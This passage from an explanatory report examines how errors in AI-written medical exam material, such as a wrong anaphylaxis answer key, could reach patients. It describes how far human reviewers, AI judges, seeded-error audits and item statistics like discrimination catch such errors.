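Three marks is a small amount compared with ordinary luck. Imagine a candidate who could answer 60% of all possible questions correctly. On a random set of 200, the typical variation in that person's score is about:

√(200 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 7 marks

Real exams balance their topics and difficulty, so the variation is probably somewhat smaller. Many people near the pass mark would still get a different result on another version. A wrong answer key is a preventable mistake that takes marks from the people who know the right treatment, whereas this kind of bad luck is unavoidable and affects everyone alike.

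### Do exam scores predict patient outcomes?

Recent American research finds a modest connection between licensing scores and patient care, so misclassifying a candidate may matter to patients as well as to the candidate. Norcini and colleagues studied 196,881 hospitalisations in Pennsylvania. They found that an increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how spread out scores are) in a doctor's USMLE score was associated with 5.5% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital.

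Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* Their final set covered 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals from 2017 to 2019. The patients had a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition). Patients of the same doctor or hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so their model accounted for this grouping. It also adjusted for factors such as age and other illnesses.

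An increase of one standard deviation in the doctor's score went with 6% lower odds of death. The plausible range ran from 1% to 11%. About 27 in every 1,000 patients died, so a 6% reduction in the odds means roughly:

26.6 − 25.1 = 1.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients

NBME, which co-sponsors the exam, conducted the research. The result agrees with a study of another exam, which the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) uses to certify specialists. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of judging new doctors: the ABIM exam and the rating that training programmes give at the end of residency (supervised hospital training).

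ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* covers half a million hospitalisations and nearly 7,000 new hospital doctors. Higher exam scores were associated with fewer deaths and readmissions, but higher ratings from supervisors were not. The exam therefore seems to measure something that the ratings don't. If so, a school or hospital can't rely on those ratings to make up for a flawed exam.

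Correlation does not show that the knowledge tested on the exam saved the patients. Doctors with high scores may also be more diligent, or may get jobs at better hospitals in ways that the adjustments miss. In Abulela and colleagues' analysis, patients whose doctors had trained outside the United States had 17% lower odds of death, a larger difference than the one for exam scores, but few people would conclude that studying medicine abroad saved them. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum*, a critique of the exam's influence on teaching, also argues that attributing a patient's outcome to one doctor's score is too simple, because a whole team provides the care.

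The analysis also leaves out people who never passed the USMLE, the group that matters most for setting a pass mark, because they could not get a licence and so had no patients in the data. Abulela and colleagues think the true relationship is therefore stronger than the one they measured. They also did not look for a particular score at which patients' risk changes.

### What the scores imply about one faulty question

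These results suggest that misclassification from a few wrong keys has a small average effect on patients. Suppose one standard deviation on the imaginary exam is 15 marks. A candidate who deserves 117 is a fifth of a standard deviation below one who deserves 120. If the whole correlation is causal and applies equally near the pass mark, the weaker candidate's patients would have about 1.2% higher odds of death, or about one extra death for every 3,000 patients like those in Pennsylvania. This harm is worth preventing, but it comes from a small difference in general knowledge, and only a few candidates are close enough to the pass mark to be affected.

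The correlation is much weaker evidence about the effect of learning one false fact. A single question hardly changes a total score, so the relationship between scores and deaths would look almost the same if the answer key for the anaphylaxis question were wrong. The patients in the Pennsylvania research also did not have anaphylaxis. A doctor could have an excellent score, treat heart failure well and still give the wrong drug for anaphylaxis. Evidence that an exam predicts outcomes in general therefore does not show that each of its questions is safe.

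### From 20 schools to 540 practitioners

Suppose 20 schools use the same AI-written module containing the anaphylaxis error, and each has 150 graduates a year. If 60% of those graduates learn the wrong treatment order, and 30% of that group still believe it when they start treating patients without close supervision, roughly 540 graduates a year would bring the error into practice.

20 × 150 = 3,000 graduates

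3,000 × 0.6 = 1,800 who learn the error

1,800 × 0.3 = 540 who keep it

Both percentages are assumptions, and no experiment described above provides a value for either. The result changes a lot if they are wrong:

| | 10% keep it | 30% keep it | 60% keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% learn it | 90 | 270 | 540 |
| 60% learn it | 180 | 540 | 1,080 |
| 90% learn it | 270 | 810 | 1,620 |

The number of schools that teach the error matters just as much. Under the original assumptions, a lecturer's mistake at one school would leave 27 practitioners with the wrong belief. A popular textbook written by people can also spread an error widely. But schools that share an AI-written framework, or ask the same model for their own modules, could end up teaching the same mistake without knowing that it has a common source.

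Estimating how many patients are affected requires more assumptions. If each of the 540 practitioners is the first to treat one case of anaphylaxis every two years, together they see 270 cases a year. If a colleague or a printed protocol corrects the treatment in 80% of those cases, 54 patients a year receive an antihistamine first. Most would probably survive, since deaths from anaphylaxis are rare, but the delay in correct treatment would put some at greater risk.

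None of the studies described here traces an AI-written error to an injured patient. They cover separate parts of the path from error to patient, mostly with non-medical material, and the least certain part is what happens at work. The number of practitioners affected also depends on how long the mistake goes unnoticed. If the 20 schools teach the module unchanged for three years, then under the same assumptions 1,620 practitioners would be left with the wrong treatment order.

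## Can human or AI reviewers find the errors?

A reviewer who spots the anaphylaxis mistake before the first class would keep it from reaching any student.

Human and AI reviewers both find many errors, but neither is reliable enough to be the only check. In an NBME study of experienced question writers, two physicians who rated the same AI-written draft disagreed about a third of the time. The best AI models of late 2026 caught nearly every mistake planted in a set of medical calculations, while weaker models accepted most worksheets that left out one important step. A second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first. None of this research measures how many wrong answer keys an ordinary exam committee misses, but a school could measure this by planting errors.

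### Ten physicians and 512 drafts

Afrin and colleagues, most of whom work at NBME, asked ten physicians to judge 512 exam questions that GPT-4 had drafted. All ten had long experience writing questions for high-stakes exams. They worked in five pairs matched by specialty, and both members of each pair rated the same set of about 100 drafts.

For each draft, a physician saw the patient case and the answer marked correct, and picked suitable wrong answers from a list of up to 12. The physician then rated the draft as a helpful starting point if it needed only minor changes, or as unhelpful if it needed substantial rewriting. Correcting up to three small details of the patient's history or examination counted as a minor change.

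Physicians chose "helpful" in 70.8% of their ratings. The strictest physician chose it for 47.1% of drafts and the most lenient for 88.8%, although some of the gap may be because the pairs covered different topics. Both physicians in a pair chose "helpful" for 280 drafts and "unhelpful" for 68, and they disagreed on the other 164.

The paper gives the rate of agreement as 67.1%, while its counts work out at 68.0%. Either figure flatters the reviewers, because two people who both say "helpful" most of the time will often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

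kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two physicians each chose "helpful" for a random 70.8% of drafts, the result would be:

Chance agreement = 0.708² + 0.292² = 0.587

kappa = (0.680 − 0.587) / (1 − 0.587) = 0.225

The published kappa is 0.223, which means the physicians' agreement was less than a quarter of the way from chance to perfect, even after written instructions and a training session with three practice questions. Kappa for the five pairs ranged from 0.078, barely above chance, to 0.376.

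Some of this disagreement is harmless. During training, the physicians pointed out that one small change can take a lot of work, while several superficial ones take little. Two physicians could therefore notice the same fault and disagree only about how long it would take to fix.

The 70.8% is also not an accuracy rate, because a draft can be helpful without being correct. A physician who noticed that the anaphylaxis question had the wrong key could still call it helpful, since changing the key from the antihistamine to adrenaline takes a few seconds. An accurate question could be unhelpful because it is too easy. The figure is also old, since the study used the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

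The finding that experts struggle to agree is less likely to go out of date. In the Cologne trial, Linde and colleagues asked four experts to rate questions. The experts' agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.18 for suitability and 0.07 for teaching quality.

Differences between reviewers may also help explain why published error rates vary so much. Afrin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which specialists wanted to replace only 0.5% of GPT-4's questions and revise another 15%. The physicians in Bedi and colleagues' study faulted 36%, though a single objection was enough to count a question as faulty, and the two studies used different prompts and topics. Still, a school that relied on the first panel would judge the risk to be much lower than one that relied on the second.

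### When GPT-4 judged its own drafts

Afrin and colleagues also tested whether software could do the first round of sorting. They labelled a draft unhelpful if at least one physician had rated it unhelpful. A program that called every draft helpful would be right 54.7% of the time. GPT-4 was right 58.6% of the time when given review criteria and two rated examples with the physicians' reasons. The best program, a smaller language model trained on the physicians' ratings, reached 60.4%.

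Leaving out the drafts on which the two physicians disagreed hardly helped. On the remaining 348, GPT-4's best result was 81.5%, compared with 80.5% for labeling every draft helpful.

GPT-4 rated 126 of the 164 disputed drafts (77%) "helpful", matching the more lenient of the two physicians' ratings. These were not clear mistakes, because one physician had also found each draft helpful, but a first screen should err towards caution.

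GPT-4 also gave different reasons from the physicians. Its explanations were 4.6 times as long on average, and it often praised a draft as clear and concise. In one example, the case described what could be sudden kidney damage from a drug, but the answer marked correct was protein or blood in the urine, which such patients may not have. The case also mentioned shortness of breath but never followed it up. The physician pointed out both problems. GPT-4 called the question clear and relevant, and suggested only a small change to the wording of the answer.

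The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have found the drafts easy to understand partly because it wrote them.

### Newer AI judges

Later models are much better at finding flaws in how questions are written. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, Aydin, Coşkun and Hamal (2026) gave three models and three specialists in medical education 85 questions that staff at a Turkish medical school had written for an exam. The reviewers looked for flaws listed in NBME's writing guide, such as negative wording or options that give away the answer.

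The specialists found, by majority vote, at least one flaw in 50 of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 43 of those 50 and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 44, while Llama 3.3 flagged only five. Claude and Gemini also each flagged 12 of the 35 questions that the specialists had passed.

The two better models were strongest on flaws visible in the wording. They agreed almost perfectly with the specialists about which questions were negatively worded (kappa 0.897). They did much worse at judging whether the correct answer stood out from the others. Gemini and the specialists each flagged 14 questions for this flaw, but mostly different ones (kappa 0.059). The specialists also disagreed with one another on subtler judgements. When they rated how well each question matched its learning outcome on a five-point scale, all three gave the same score to only one question in 85.

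None of this tested whether the medicine was right. If the antihistamine question were neatly written, it would pass a check of this kind.

*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) comes closer to testing the content. It gave 12 models from October 2026 the kind of calculations hospital physicists do, such as working out how long a machine should deliver radiation. The models also checked a colleague's calculations, half of which contained one planted error. Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on at most 4% of the correct calculations.

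That is a strong result, though most of the planted errors were large, and a calculation has a more definite answer than many clinical questions. False alarms would also be more of a burden in real use, where errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 exam questions have the wrong key and a checker performs exactly at those two limits:

Real errors flagged = 10 × 0.967 = about 10

False alarms = 990 × 0.04 = about 40

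Only one alarm in five would be real. Even so, a clinician would have 50 questions to examine closely instead of 1,000.

AI checkers can find errors in material that people have published. *MedCalc-Bench*, a test of AI on clinical calculations, came with reference answers that language models helped produce. Nusrat cites an audit that flagged the answers to 27.3% of the test questions as probably wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes AI agents that audited the same set of answers. A physician reviewed seven of the suspicious cases and agreed with the agents on all of them. However, the physician was one of the paper's authors and read the agents' criticism alongside each case, so the review was not independent.

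An AI judge can also help catch errors that the first human reader misses. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) examined 124 passages of chatbot answers to health questions where an AI judge disagreed with the original human label. Medical experts settled the disagreements and confirmed factual errors that the first readers had missed. This method cannot reveal errors that both the AI and the first reader missed, because the experts review only disagreements.

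### Lenient judges and missing sources

AI judges in health care usually agree with experts, but the rate depends on whether agreement means matching at least one expert or most of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement of 66% to 96% in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. In one study, an AI judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

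GPT-4's leniency may not be unusual. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges and two clinicians assessed whether 50 AI responses dealt properly with uncertainty. All four AI judges approved more responses than the stricter clinician did. Adding more AI judges would not have corrected this, since all four leaned toward approval.

A checker also needs the right documents. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), AI judges reviewed the work of agents that use electronic health records. Some mistakes did not show in an agent's final answer, and the judges could detect them only with the data that the record system had returned. Seeing the agent's reasoning added little, and models specialised in medicine were not necessarily better judges. For an exam question, the equivalent would be to give the checker the current guideline as well as the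 writer's explanation.

Omissions are even harder to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a test in which researchers removed facts from doctors' notes and asked AI judges to find what was missing. The best set-ups found between 24.6% and 36.9% of the omissions. In a comparable test, physicians who could not see the original source caught about a quarter to a third of omissions.

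Someone who reviews an AI-written competency framework without an outside list of skills is in a similar position to those physicians. But curricula differ from doctors' notes, so reviewers may not catch errors at exactly the same rate.

### Why a careful person might pass a wrong key

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output with less checking than it needs. Nusrat notes that clinicians sometimes follow incorrect advice from decision-support software. There is less direct evidence about people who review exam questions, but they may also be vulnerable, because AI drafts usually read well and a reviewer who has approved 50 good ones may expect the next to be good.

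Reviewers' comments in *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology* show that the quality of AI-written questions can vary greatly. One faculty member called a question "well written and ready to use without edits", while a comment on another read "Question answer totally incorrect as initially written". Reviewers caught that error, but *AI-generated multiple-choice questions in health science education* warns that others are harder to see, such as an outdated treatment or a local practice presented as a universal rule. It recommends checking AI-written questions more closely than human-written ones.

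Fatigue could make this worse. The physicians in Bedi and colleagues' study spent an average of 3.21 minutes checking each question. At that pace, one person would need a long time to review a full exam:

200 × 3.21 minutes = 642 minutes, or 10.7 hours

If two of the 200 answer keys are wrong, the reviewer might read 100 correct questions before reaching the first error. The single expert who reviewed California's bar exam faced a similar task.

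Reviewers may also be more likely to miss a wrong answer key if they see it before answering the question themselves. A reviewer who reads the anaphylaxis case and sees the antihistamine marked as correct may look for reasons it could be right, such as that antihistamines treat hives and the patient has hives. A reviewer who has to answer first would probably choose adrenaline and then notice the conflict. NBME's physicians saw the key together with the case, which suited a study of how much editing a draft needed but would be a weaker way to look for wrong keys. None of these studies compared the two orders of review, so this is an inference from how people follow bad advice in other settings.

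AI checkers face a similar problem, but seeing the written steps can also help them. Nusrat showed models either a colleague's full worksheet or only the final result. In one test, the worksheet left out a correction for distance, which made the radiation dose 3% to 6.5% too high. GPT-6 Luna included the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations, yet it accepted 16 of 20 worksheets that left it out. The written steps seem to have misled it. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with the steps. It caught the omission in all 20 worksheets but accepted six of the 20 wrong results when it saw only the results.

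### Can reviewers tell which questions came from AI?

Reviewers can't give AI-written questions extra attention unless they know which ones they are, and reading a question is a poor way to tell whether AI wrote it. In Bedi and colleagues' study, three physicians and two medical students identified the source correctly 51.8% of the time, which is about chance. The students and physicians in Cologne were correct 49% of the time.

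Specialists did even worse with Claude's endodontics questions. Damor and colleagues asked ten reviewers to distinguish them from faculty questions, and the reviewers were right only about 29% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Individual scores ranged from 10% to 40%. The reviewers apparently noticed a difference but misinterpreted it, perhaps because they took the more polished questions for faculty work.

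A school would therefore have to record each question's source at the time of drafting. Labeling a question with its source might change how people judge it.

In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues (2026) had 145 second-year medical students in Bonn answer 40 practice questions on the nervous system, half written by a faculty member and half by ChatGPT. The questions came in two blocks of 20, one labelled as written by a medical educator and the other as written by ChatGPT, but each block contained ten questions from each source. The students rated every question for relevance and wording on a seven-point scale.

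Labeling a question as ChatGPT's lowered the odds of a higher wording rating by 43%, whoever had written it. The differences in average ratings were small, however, with every group's average for wording between 5.44 and 5.82 out of 7. The label also slightly lowered ratings for relevance. Regardless of the label, students considered the questions ChatGPT had actually written more relevant than the faculty member's, possibly because they were easier. Students answered 77% of ChatGPT's questions correctly, compared with 48% of the faculty member's.

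The experiment shows that a label can make people judge style a little more harshly. It does not show whether a label helps them find wrong answers, because an expert had already confirmed that ChatGPT's questions were accurate. The raters were students preparing for an exam, and experienced reviewers may react differently. A label would be useful if it made reviewers look up more facts, but it would waste their time if they only rewrote more sentences.

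### Why a second model may miss the same mistake

Many systems use one model to write a question and another to check it. This works best if the two make different mistakes. But models learn from much of the same text. If that text often puts antihistamines first, both may treat the wrong answer as correct.

Large comparisons confirm that models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 general multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models from different companies also tended to make the same errors. The overlap may be greater in some specialised fields.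 In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Taking a vote among many models therefore adds less than one might expect. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models 3,076 medical questions. The majority vote was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the best single model. All 12 models missed 107 of the questions, though some of these may have been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. A disagreement between the models and the key is a reason for a clinician to check the question, since either could be wrong.

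Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The calculation uses the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

= 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

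The nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong. Human annotators did better on the same measure, with the equivalent of 5.8 independent votes. These were general language tasks, so the exact figures may not apply to medicine.

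Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the case where both checkers accept the same false claim. If the first checker wrongly accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the second accepts a share p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

Both accept = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of faulty questions and the other accepts 5%. Out of 1,000 faulty questions, the number that get past both depends on how much their errors overlap:

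| Overlap between the checkers' errors | Faulty questions that both accept |
|---|---|
| None (r = 0) | 5 |
| Average overlap in the study (r = 0.25) | 21 |
| Complete: the better checker's misses are all shared | 50 |

With average overlap between the errors the two checkers miss, four times as many faulty questions get through as multiplying their miss rates would give. The second checker is still worth having, because it cuts the number of faulty questions missed from 50 with the better checker alone to 21.

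Choosing an AI checker from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and used two methods to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors under both methods. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% under one method, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under the other. Each checker's accuracy mattered more than its family.

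Nusrat's test of the missing distance correction shows how a checker's own mistake can carry over. Each model did 20 calculations and then reviewed 20 worksheets without the correction:

| Model | Own calculations correct | Faulty worksheets accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 17 |

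Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the correction every time. When it saw only a colleague's final result, it accepted all 20 wrong results and rejected 19 of the 20 correct ones, offering its own wrong number instead. An exam editor who trusted a checker like this would replace correct answer keys with wrong ones. Nusrat chose this error after seeing some models miss it in the main test, so the table does not show how common such failures are.

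Disagreement between models is still a useful warning, and it caught most of the faulty questions in Bedi and colleagues' study. Agreement is weaker evidence that a question is sound, because physicians also found faults in three of the 25 questions (12%) on which all five models agreed with GPT-4's answer key.

A system can also flag too many questions. Lombardi, Destere and colleagues (2026), in *Ambiguity Detection in Medical Exams via Large Language Models*, had four models answer 264 questions from French medical exams. They marked a question as ambiguous if at least two models got it wrong in different ways. This rule marked at least 171 questions (65%), so reviewers would still have to check most of them. The rule deliberately ignores cases where the models all give the same wrong answer, which the researchers treat as a shared misconception. A separate warning for low scores can catch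 those cases if the answer key is right, but if the key contains the same misconception, the models get full marks and the question looks fine.

### Planting errors to measure the reviewers

A school can use a seeded-error audit to measure how well its reviewers find errors. Clinicians carefully check a set of material, then insert known errors into some of it. Reviewers check all of it as they normally would, without knowing which parts were altered. The organisers then count how many of the planted errors the reviewers found, and remove every altered item before it can reach a student.

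Suppose the reviewers find 28 of 40 planted errors:

Catch rate = 28 / 40 = 70%

Forty errors is a small sample, so the true catch rate could be well above or below 70%. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) is about 55% to 82%. With 160 planted errors and the same catch rate, it would narrow to about 62% to 77%.

The catch rate helps to estimate how many real errors remain. If the reviewers also found 14 genuine mistakes in the same material, the estimate is:

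Total real errors = 14 / 0.70 = 20

Errors still there = 20 − 14 = 6

About 11 errors would remain if the catch rate is 55%, the low end of the range, and about 3 if it is 82%, the high end. An exam committee that knew only about the 14 corrections might have assumed that the material was free of errors.

An average can hide a serious weakness, so the organisers should plant several kinds of error and count each one. The 28 successes might look like this:

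| Planted error | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug marked as correct | 10 | 9 |
| Dose ten times too high | 10 | 9 |
| Advice from a replaced guideline | 10 | 6 |
| Necessary skill missing from a module | 10 | 4 |

These reviewers would be good at finding wrong drugs and doses but would miss most of the gaps in the curriculum. With only ten errors of each kind, the true catch rate for missing skills is very uncertain and could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. The organisers also need to count false alarms, since a reviewer who objected to everything would find all 40 errors. They could also label a random half of the material as AI-written to test whether the label helps reviewers find mistakes.

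Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the same AI judge scored 0.939 on errors the researchers had constructed and 0.827 on errors from a physician-curated set. People may also read more carefully if they know an audit is under way. Both effects would make the catch rate too high and the estimate of remaining errors too low. If reviewers found only half of the real errors in the example, 14 would remain instead of 6.

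The organisers also cannot plant an error that they don't recognise as one. If they wrongly believe that an antihistamine is the first-line treatment for anaphylaxis, they will put a question with that answer among the correct ones, and a reviewer's objection to it will look like a false alarm. They should therefore check every apparent false alarm against the current guideline before counting it against the reviewer.

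## What do exam statistics catch and miss?

When hundreds of candidates answer a question, the pattern of their choices can reveal a wrong answer key that the reviewers missed.

Discrimination statistics work well for catching a wrong answer key if candidates have learned the right treatment, because the strongest candidates will reject the false answer. They fail if candidates have learned the same error as the key. In an invented example worked through later in this section, a wrong key has a discrimination of −0.17 among candidates who were taught correctly and 0.39, which would normally count as good, among candidates who were taught the error. Language models can't yet replace the candidates. In a 2026 study of 828 questions from Spanish exams, the correlation between how difficult people and models found the questions was only 0.40.

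### From a score to a licence

Validating an exam means building the case that its scores support the decision people want to base on them. Three American associations publish the main guidance on testing, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last updated in 2014. Under the Standards, validity applies to a particular use of an exam's scores rather than to the exam itself, so the same scores may be good evidence for licensing a nurse but poor evidence for ranking nursing schools.

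The measurement theorist Michael Kane divides the case into four steps. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) apply these steps to professional exams in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*. An error in AI-written material can invalidate any of them.

| Step | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Marks reflect how well candidates answered | The key gives the mark for an antihistamine |
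| Generalisation | The score would be similar on other questions from the same field | The blueprint leaves out most emergencies |
| Extrapolation | People who do well on the exam do well with patients | High scorers have learned the wrong treatment |
| Decision | People above the cut score are safe to license | The panel set the cut score too low |

Margolis and colleagues consider evidence for scoring and generalisation much easier to produce, because exam bodies have refined those procedures over many years. They warn that the whole argument is only as strong as its weakest part. A wrong answer key makes the argument fail at the scoring step, where an exam body may feel most confident.

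Ideally, evidence for a licensing exam would show that people who pass practise competently and people who fail do not. Nobody can collect this evidence because, as in the Pennsylvania research, people who fail have no patients. Specialist certification is usually voluntary, so researchers can compare doctors with and without it. In their chapter, Margolis and colleagues cite a finding that certified internists are five times less likely to face disciplinary action. But doctors who seek certification may differ in other ways, and one of the chapter's three authors works for the board that certifies internists.

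Questions written by software need extra evidence that they are valid. *Three Sources of Validation Evidence* (2022), by Gierl, NBME's Kimberly Swygert and colleagues, describes three kinds for medical licensing exams. The first is a precise definition of the item, including what can vary and within what limits. The second is a table of the content and rules used to generate the questions, so that an expert can verify the medical assumptions. The third is statistics on how candidates respond to the right and wrong options.

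The paper was about templates, in which an expert's rule determines the answer. Song and Weber cite it in *Human-in-the-loop AI*, a workshop for medical educators, before turning to language models, which have no such rule to inspect. A model can write a table of its assumptions on request, but the table may not reflect how it arrived at the question. The argument for a question's validity therefore has to rely more on statistics. *A suggestive approach for assessing item quality, usability and validity*, a study of template-written questions for medical students, relied on statistics too, but it also had the support of the medical reasoning built into its templates, which a question from a single chatbot prompt lacks.

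The 2014 Standards predate ChatGPT, and a committee is revising them. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists NBME's Ye Tong as a co-chair. In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, respondents wanted the new edition to cover AI and automation.

### Pretesting and key validation

Margolis and colleagues think automatically generated questions still need pretesting on real candidates. Attempts to predict a question's statistics from its features, or from other questions made with the same template, have not worked well enough to replace pretesting.

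After a scored exam, analysts check the questions again in a step called key validation. They look at how many people chose each option and whether stronger candidates were more likely to choose the answer marked correct. Schnabel, who analyses exams for a certifying board, explains in *The Science of Testing* (2018) that analysts can use these figures to find questions that might be flawed, but not to prove that they are.

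NBME's guide for question writers, in a copy posted by UCNS, which certifies neurology subspecialists, has an example of a question with the wrong key:

| Share choosing each option | B (marked correct) | C |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter of students | 1% | 91% |
| Bottom quarter | 6% | 51% |
| All students | 2% | 76% |

The item's discrimination is −0.21. The correct answer is almost certainly C, and changing the key to C would give a facility of 0.76 and a positive discrimination. Under the guide, a content expert still has to confirm the change.

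Other faults leave different patterns. In another of the guide's examples, 43% of students chose a distractor and 31% chose the key, and even the top quarter slightly preferred the distractor, which suggests that the question had two right answers. A large change in facility from one year's class to the next may mean that the question has leaked, its medical content is out of date or teachers have dropped the topic.

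This kind of change appears in exam statistics only after students start learning the new treatment, so exam bodies also watch for new guidance. When advice on hormone replacement therapy changed in the early 2000s, the USMLE reviewed its questions on the subject.

### Comparing candidates with similar scores

A question may be harder for one group for reasons unrelated to medicine, such as an idiom that candidates trained abroad don't know. To find such questions, analysts look for differential item functioning, where candidates from different groups with similar total scores do differently on a particular question. Comparing the groups' average results isn't enough, because one group may know more medicine.

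Imagine that 100 home-trained candidates and 100 trained abroad all scored between 120 and 129 on an exam. On one question, 80 of the home-trained candidates choose the key, compared with 60 of the others:

Odds for home-trained candidates = 80/20 = 4

Odds for candidates trained abroad = 60/40 = 1.5

Odds ratio = 4/1.5 = 2.7

A ratio of 1 means no difference. A common method combines the ratios from all the score bands, and experts then read any question with a large gap. Some gaps are legitimate. Margolis and colleagues note that female oncologists more often focus on breast cancer and male oncologists on prostate cancer, so a difference on questions about either cancer may reflect experience.

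Comparing how different groups of candidates answer a question might catch some AI errors. If a British exam listed an American treatment as the correct answer, candidates trained in the United States would do unusually well on that question. Analysts could also compare schools, because students taught to give antihistamines first would choose that answer far more often than equally strong students elsewhere. But if every school had used the same module, the comparison would show no gap.

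### Setting the cut score

The panel method described earlier, which averages experts' estimates for barely competent candidates, is called the Angoff method. Licensing exams use versions of it more than any other method. If three panellists' estimates add up to 114, 121 and 125 on a 200-question exam, the recommended pass mark is:

(114 + 121 + 125) / 3 = 120

Margolis and colleagues say the estimates are difficult to make. Experts who qualified long ago may expect too much because they forget how little a new practitioner knows, or too little because they underestimate how hard candidates revise. Some panels therefore use the Hofstee method as a second check. Each member states the highest and lowest pass marks and failure rates they would accept, and the panel compares these with the result of its question-by-question estimates.

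The choice of panellists can also affect the pass mark. Established practitioners might gain from a high one that limits competition, while educators might prefer a low one that makes their courses look successful. Margolis and colleagues cite a recommendation to include equal numbers of experienced practitioners, newly licensed practitioners and educators.

Retakes weaken whatever standard the panel sets. Someone with a 20% chance of passing on each attempt has about a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts.

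Panellists read every question and might notice a wrong key, but their task is to judge difficulty. A panellist who expects 85% of barely competent candidates to know the treatment for anaphylaxis may enter 0.85 without questioning the antihistamine keyed as the answer. The pass mark would then stay at 120, although a candidate who knew every correct treatment could score only 199.

### One wrong key, two groups of students

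These figures are invented. Two groups of 200 candidates each take an exam that includes the faulty anaphylaxis question, scored with the antihistamine as the correct answer. One group learned to give adrenaline first, and the other learned from the faulty module. The table compares the 54 highest and 54 lowest scorers in each group.

| | Taught the correct treatment | Taught the error |
|---|---|---|
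| High scorers choosing the antihistamine | 6 of 54 | 48 of 54 |
| Low scorers choosing the antihistamine | 15 of 54 | 27 of 54 |
| Facility | 21/108 = 0.19 | 75/108 = 0.69 |
| Discrimination | (6 − 15)/54 = −0.17 | (48 − 27)/54 = 0.39 |
| Likely outcome | Flagged for review | Accepted |

Among students who were taught correctly, few choose the wrong answer that the exam marks as correct, and those who do are mostly weaker candidates. An analyst would notice both signs. Among students who were taught the error, the strongest learned it best, so the exam statistics look normal.

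The question would also pass a typical school's checks. Boston University's *Best Practices in Multiple Choice Question Writing* (2025) sets a benchmark of more than 0.30 for discrimination and recommends that each distractor attract 5% to 25% of students. If 5 of the high scorers and 12 of the low scorers in the group taught the error choose adrenaline, that is 17 of 108, or 16%. The correct treatment would then fall within the range recommended for a wrong option.

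Exam statistics measure how much candidates agree with each other, not whether the answer key is medically correct. Both groups answered the same question and were scored against the same wrong key. Only their teaching differed.

A correct key can look wrong for the same reason. If the exam marked adrenaline as correct, the figures for the misled group would be:

Facility = 17/108 = 0.16

Discrimination = (5 − 12)/54 = −0.13

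An analyst would now flag the question even though it is sound. A reviewer who checked the national guideline would keep the answer key and discover that the teaching was wrong. But a teacher who relied on the faulty module might change the key to the antihistamine. The question's discrimination would then rise to 0.39, which would seem to confirm the change.

### When only some schools teach the error

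A national exam can expose a wrong answer key more easily than a school's own exam because its candidates come from many schools. If only some candidates learned the same error, the other candidates' answers can still expose it.

The invented figures can be combined to show how many. Assume that the candidates who learned the error are spread evenly among the high and low scorers, and call their share of all candidates s. The discrimination of the question with the antihistamine as its key is then:

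Discrimination = −0.17 + 0.56s

| Share of candidates taught the error | Facility | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | −0.17 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| All | 0.69 | 0.39 |

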